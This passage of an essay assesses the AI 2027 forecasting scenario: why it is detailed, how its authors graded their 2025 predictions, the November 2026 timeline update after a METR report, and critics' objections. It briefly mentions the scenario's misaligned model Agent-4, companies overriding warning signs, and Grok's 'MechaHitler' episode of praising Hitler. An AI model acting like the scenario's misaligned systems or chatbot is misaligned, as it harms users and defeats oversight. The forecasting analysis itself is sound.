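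In an interview with AXRP, Lifland discusses the trade-off between a scenario's detail and its likelihood, and argues that the detail is still worthwhile. He says one reason for writing *AI 2027* was that he knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

Kokotajlo's group also values detail because it exposes gaps in a plan, which the group calls "scenario scrutiny". For example, once its writers had to give dates for the slowdown ending, the safety work took longer than OpenBrain's lead would last. They made up the difference with computing power from other American companies, a step that readers can judge because the scenario spells it out.

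This kind of test can find an inconsistency but can't show that a consistent story is likely. An author can also fill a gap in the story by adding a convenient event. The best safeguard against this is a reader who disagrees with the author and knows which events the story depends on. A critic of the slowdown ending could ask, for example, whether the president would have the legal power to confiscate the chips in time.

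Details also let outsiders score a forecast, which they could not have done with a warning that AI might progress quickly. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

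| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
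| AI's speed-up of software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Behind pace |

The 65% comes from averaging the results by category, so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, would not dominate. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%. The graph that titotal criticised also affects the score. METR's measure of coding ability had moved at 0.66 of the pace on that mistaken graph, but at 1.04 of the pace that a typical run of the original model implied for a 2027 takeoff.

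The authors judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, such as companies training a model to follow a written specification, which they already did when *AI 2027* came out. An outside grader might have been stricter, though the authors published their scores in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

At 65% of the pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecast was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The forecasts changed a great deal over the year, and the entries below refer to different milestones.

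| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI codes autonomously in the early 2030s, and superintelligence arrives around 2034, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) |
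| November 2026 | An AI better than people at AI research is likely in 2027 |

### The November update

The group titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger thezvi quotes its main claims in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The biggest influence on the update was a report on Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

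If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Group members' estimates of the chance that an AI will match top experts at all office work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

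thezvi finds shorter forecasts reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article and then became less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields, and METR did not study that step. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

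The data are hard to check. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on Anthropic's private measure of capability and other unpublished figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had published too little detail. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and AI could be speeding up research a lot at Anthropic while still failing at long tasks at OpenAI.

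### What the grades cover

Nearly all of the graded predictions concern capability, money or computing power, and only one concerns a race. *AI 2027* placed other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but its authors judged the real gap between the leading American companies to be zero to two months. One reader replied that no company was clearly ahead any more, since each led in different areas, and asked which company they thought was leading.

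The close race among American companies makes the first link more plausible in general but contradicts the story in *AI 2027*, where the leader's American rivals are too far behind to affect the debate over Agent-4. The grading did not cover the gap between China and the United States in AI, or whether the close race reduced safety work.

None of the graded predictions concerns a company overriding a warning sign, because that part of the story is set in 2027. The closest prediction is that no chatbot would misbehave in 2025 as badly as Bing's had in 2023 unless users encouraged it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, although users had prompted some of its behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wrote that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

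Correct capability predictions are weak evidence for the other links. Someone who expected fast progress and careful companies would also have predicted $18 billion in revenue, so the correct figure doesn't favour *AI 2027* over that view. Telling the two views apart would take a prediction on which they disagreed, such as whether a company would stop using a valuable model on ambiguous evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions of that general kind in 2026, but after the period the grading covered.

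The scenario's next major prediction about the race is that Chinese agents will steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. This will be hard to check, since a company might not notice a theft, and a government that did might keep it secret.
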